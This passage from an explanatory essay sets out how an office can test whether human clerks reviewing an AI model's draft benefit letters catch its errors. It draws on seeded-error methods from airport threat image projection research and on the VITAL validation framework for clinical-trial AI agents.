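To decide whether to have a review step at all, the office needs to know how the AI does alone, how people do alone, and how they do together. It could take 1,000 settled claims and run the model on all of them. Half the clerks would then decide the first 500 without the model and review its drafts of the other 500, while the remaining clerks did the reverse. No clerk would see the same claim twice, and all would get their usual time per claim. Old files leave out what a claimant said at the front desk, so this test slightly understates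 the value of a clerk's knowledge of the context.

Small benefits are hard to confirm. In Leeds, the clerks made 120 helpful changes and 98 harmful ones, a net gain of 22 letters in 10,000. If every change were equally likely to help or harm, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. York's 20 helpful changes and 198 harmful ones couldn't plausibly be chance. So a fairly small test can detect a review that does serious damage, but an office with an accurate model may need years of letters to confirm that its review does slightly more good than harm. Such an office may do better to count severe errors separately, since they are usually the reason for having the review.

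An office that has decided to keep its review can compare two versions of it. It might randomly assign letters to human-first or AI-first order, seed 200 errors in each group, and choose the main measure in advance. If clerks catch 60% of the errors in one version and 50% in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 points. To detect a difference of five points, the office would need about four times as many seeded errors.

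Assigning letters at random is simple, but reviewers may carry habits from one version to the other, as the Polish endoscopists may have done when they switched between working with and without AI. Randomly assigning each whole team to one version avoids this but requires many teams, because a comparison of only Leeds and York would mostly reflect existing differences between them. The MASAI mammography trial compared two workflows on a scale that few offices could match, and its researchers still had to wait years for the data on interval cancers.

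### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has used seeded errors for more than two decades. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US aviation officials described a new system, threat image projection (TIP), that would insert fictional guns and other threats into X-ray images of real bags. They hoped it would make screeners, the officers who inspect the images, more diligent.

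TIP typically adds a fictional threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it was fictional. It also records her hit rate, the share of fictional threats she catches. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

The best evidence that threat image projection (TIP) scores reflect the ability to find real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of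 passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, which was below their TIP hit rate. TIP therefore helps identify the better screeners but overstates how many real threats they would find.

Scores for individuals also take a lot of data. Reliability here means the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a predicted reliability of

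kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. They cite recommended minimums of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 if a score affects someone's job.

| Reliability wanted | Fictional threats per screener, first half-year | Fictional threats per screener, last half-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum by the end, so the scores no longer separated them well. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. For a benefits office, the table is a reason not to rank clerks on a few seeds each. A clerk who reads 72 letters a day, 2% of them seeded, sees fewer than 1.5 seeds a day and would need more than five months of working days to reach 159.

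### Does TIP improve detection?

TIP is also meant to help screeners find real threats. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes it as an effective way to keep officers searching, because it makes threats seem more common. Signal detection theory supports the idea. The ideal observer with a d′ of 2 caught 17% of errors at 2% prevalence. If the office added enough seeded errors to raise prevalence to 4%, and she couldn't tell them from real ones, she would catch about 28%. She would also object to about 0.5% of correct letters, up from 0.2%.

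TIP has reasonable support as a way to measure detection but much weaker support as a way to improve it, and the evidence from airports is weaker than the theory. An early American test plan by Maguire and Dunn was meant to determine whether TIP improves and maintains the detection of explosives, but it contains no results. Hit rates rose at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but they had no comparison group of screeners working without TIP, so the rise doesn't establish that TIP improves detection.

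If seeding does make reviewers more alert, an office that seeds errors for a month and measures a catch rate of 60% can't assume that the rate will hold after the seeding stops. In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) raise a similar problem with separate tests. Because people who know they are being tested probably concentrate harder, the researchers propose inserting threats into the live pictures that camera operators watch during a normal shift.

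### When seeded errors are unlike real ones

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% for images of bags. In some unrealistic images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

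*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), a later experiment with 83 screeners, suggests that they weren't mainly spotting fakes, which would have ruined the test. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points. The larger problem was that threat image projection often put threats where they were easy to see, whether or not they looked fake.

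An office that tests its clerks with planted errors can misjudge how many real errors they catch if the two sets contain different proportions of each kind. Suppose half the planted errors are wrong figures, of which clerks catch 90%, and half are missing documents, of which they catch 30%. The overall catch rate is 60%. If 80% of the model's real errors are missing documents, the expected catch rate for real errors is only 42%. The office should therefore report a catch rate for each kind of error and weight those rates by how often each kind occurs in real work, which it can learn from blind second review. The errors that a second clerk finds are also good ones to plant in later tests, because the first clerk missed them.

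Clerks may also learn to recognise seeds. If every seeded letter concerns a claim from last spring, they will soon suspect any letter with an old date. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and they recommend replacing the easy ones faster when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also note that a screener who has seen threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it added no image, which is one of their reasons for keeping covert tests as well.

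Finally, a seeded error must never take effect. In airport screening, the system removes the fictional threat and the screener examines the bag again. If an office plants an error in a live claimant's draft, the software should likewise restore the original and send it back for review, because the clerk has seen only the altered version. Using copies of old claims avoids this step, provided the payment system ignores anything the clerk enters. An AI agent's seeded action should run only in a test copy of the system, because an approved payment may be impossible to recover.

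### VITAL

Drug companies already have to validate much of the software they use, which means showing that it does its intended job. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) extend this validation to AI agents that help plan and run clinical trials, and include the human reviewer in what a company has to validate.

VITAL starts with a risk score:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

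A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The other three factors are multipliers of at least 1 that rise when an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or more likely to affect patients. An agent that weighs up trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30, which counts as very high risk.

The company has to score an agent's risk before taking human review into account, so it can't call the agent low-risk simply because someone approves the result. Review may lower the remaining risk afterwards, but it has to be "specified as a control and validated as part of the workflow".

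Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. In one of their examples, an agent ranks hospitals for a trial, but one component fails to pass on how many patients each hospital can currently take. The ranking still looks plausible, and a manager who sees only the final list can't detect the omission. An approval step placed too early misses any errors the agent makes afterwards. To test such a workflow, a company could seed an error in an early step and see whether the person at the end can detect it.

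VITAL is largely untested. Its developers, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, applied it to four uses, two based on real AstraZeneca systems and two invented as illustrations. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet show how well it works as a validation method. The multipliers are illustrative, and when the developers tried lower ones, three of the four uses dropped a risk category. They plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five systems in at least two organisations. It may measure whether independent assessors agree on the risk category and how many known failures the validation detects. The proposed measures don't include a catch rate for the people who approve the agents' work, so the evaluation could succeed without showing whether those people catch errors.

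### Results that should change people's minds

Some people want a person to review every consequential decision because they believe it makes decisions more accurate. They should reconsider if the AI alone does less harm than the AI and a clerk together, in a test that includes what claimants say at the front desk. For people who want this review for moral reasons, the result that matters is how often clerks approve refusals without reading them, not the catch rate.

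Critics who think review gives false assurance should soften their view if ordinary clerks with ordinary queues keep catching most serious errors in both seeded tests and blind second reviews. To test the critics' claim that the promise of review reassures officials, researchers could ask three groups of officials whether they would buy a system. One group would be promised human review, another would not, and the third would be promised review and told the reviewers' actual catch rate. If the promise makes no difference to what officials buy, the critics lose an important part of their case.

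Randomised trials can compare well-designed review workflows with ordinary ones. If the well-designed workflows repeatedly raised the catch rate by less than predicted by people who believe good organisational design makes review work, and did not reduce false overrides, those people would have to accept that design matters less than they thought.

The most informative test of whether people should review fewer items would compare a quick review of every letter with a slow review of only those that software selects, using the same total staff time. Testers have to plant errors in the letters before the software selects any, so that errors in letters it releases unread count as misses. Supporters of reviewing fewer items should change their minds if the slow review catches fewer serious errors overall.
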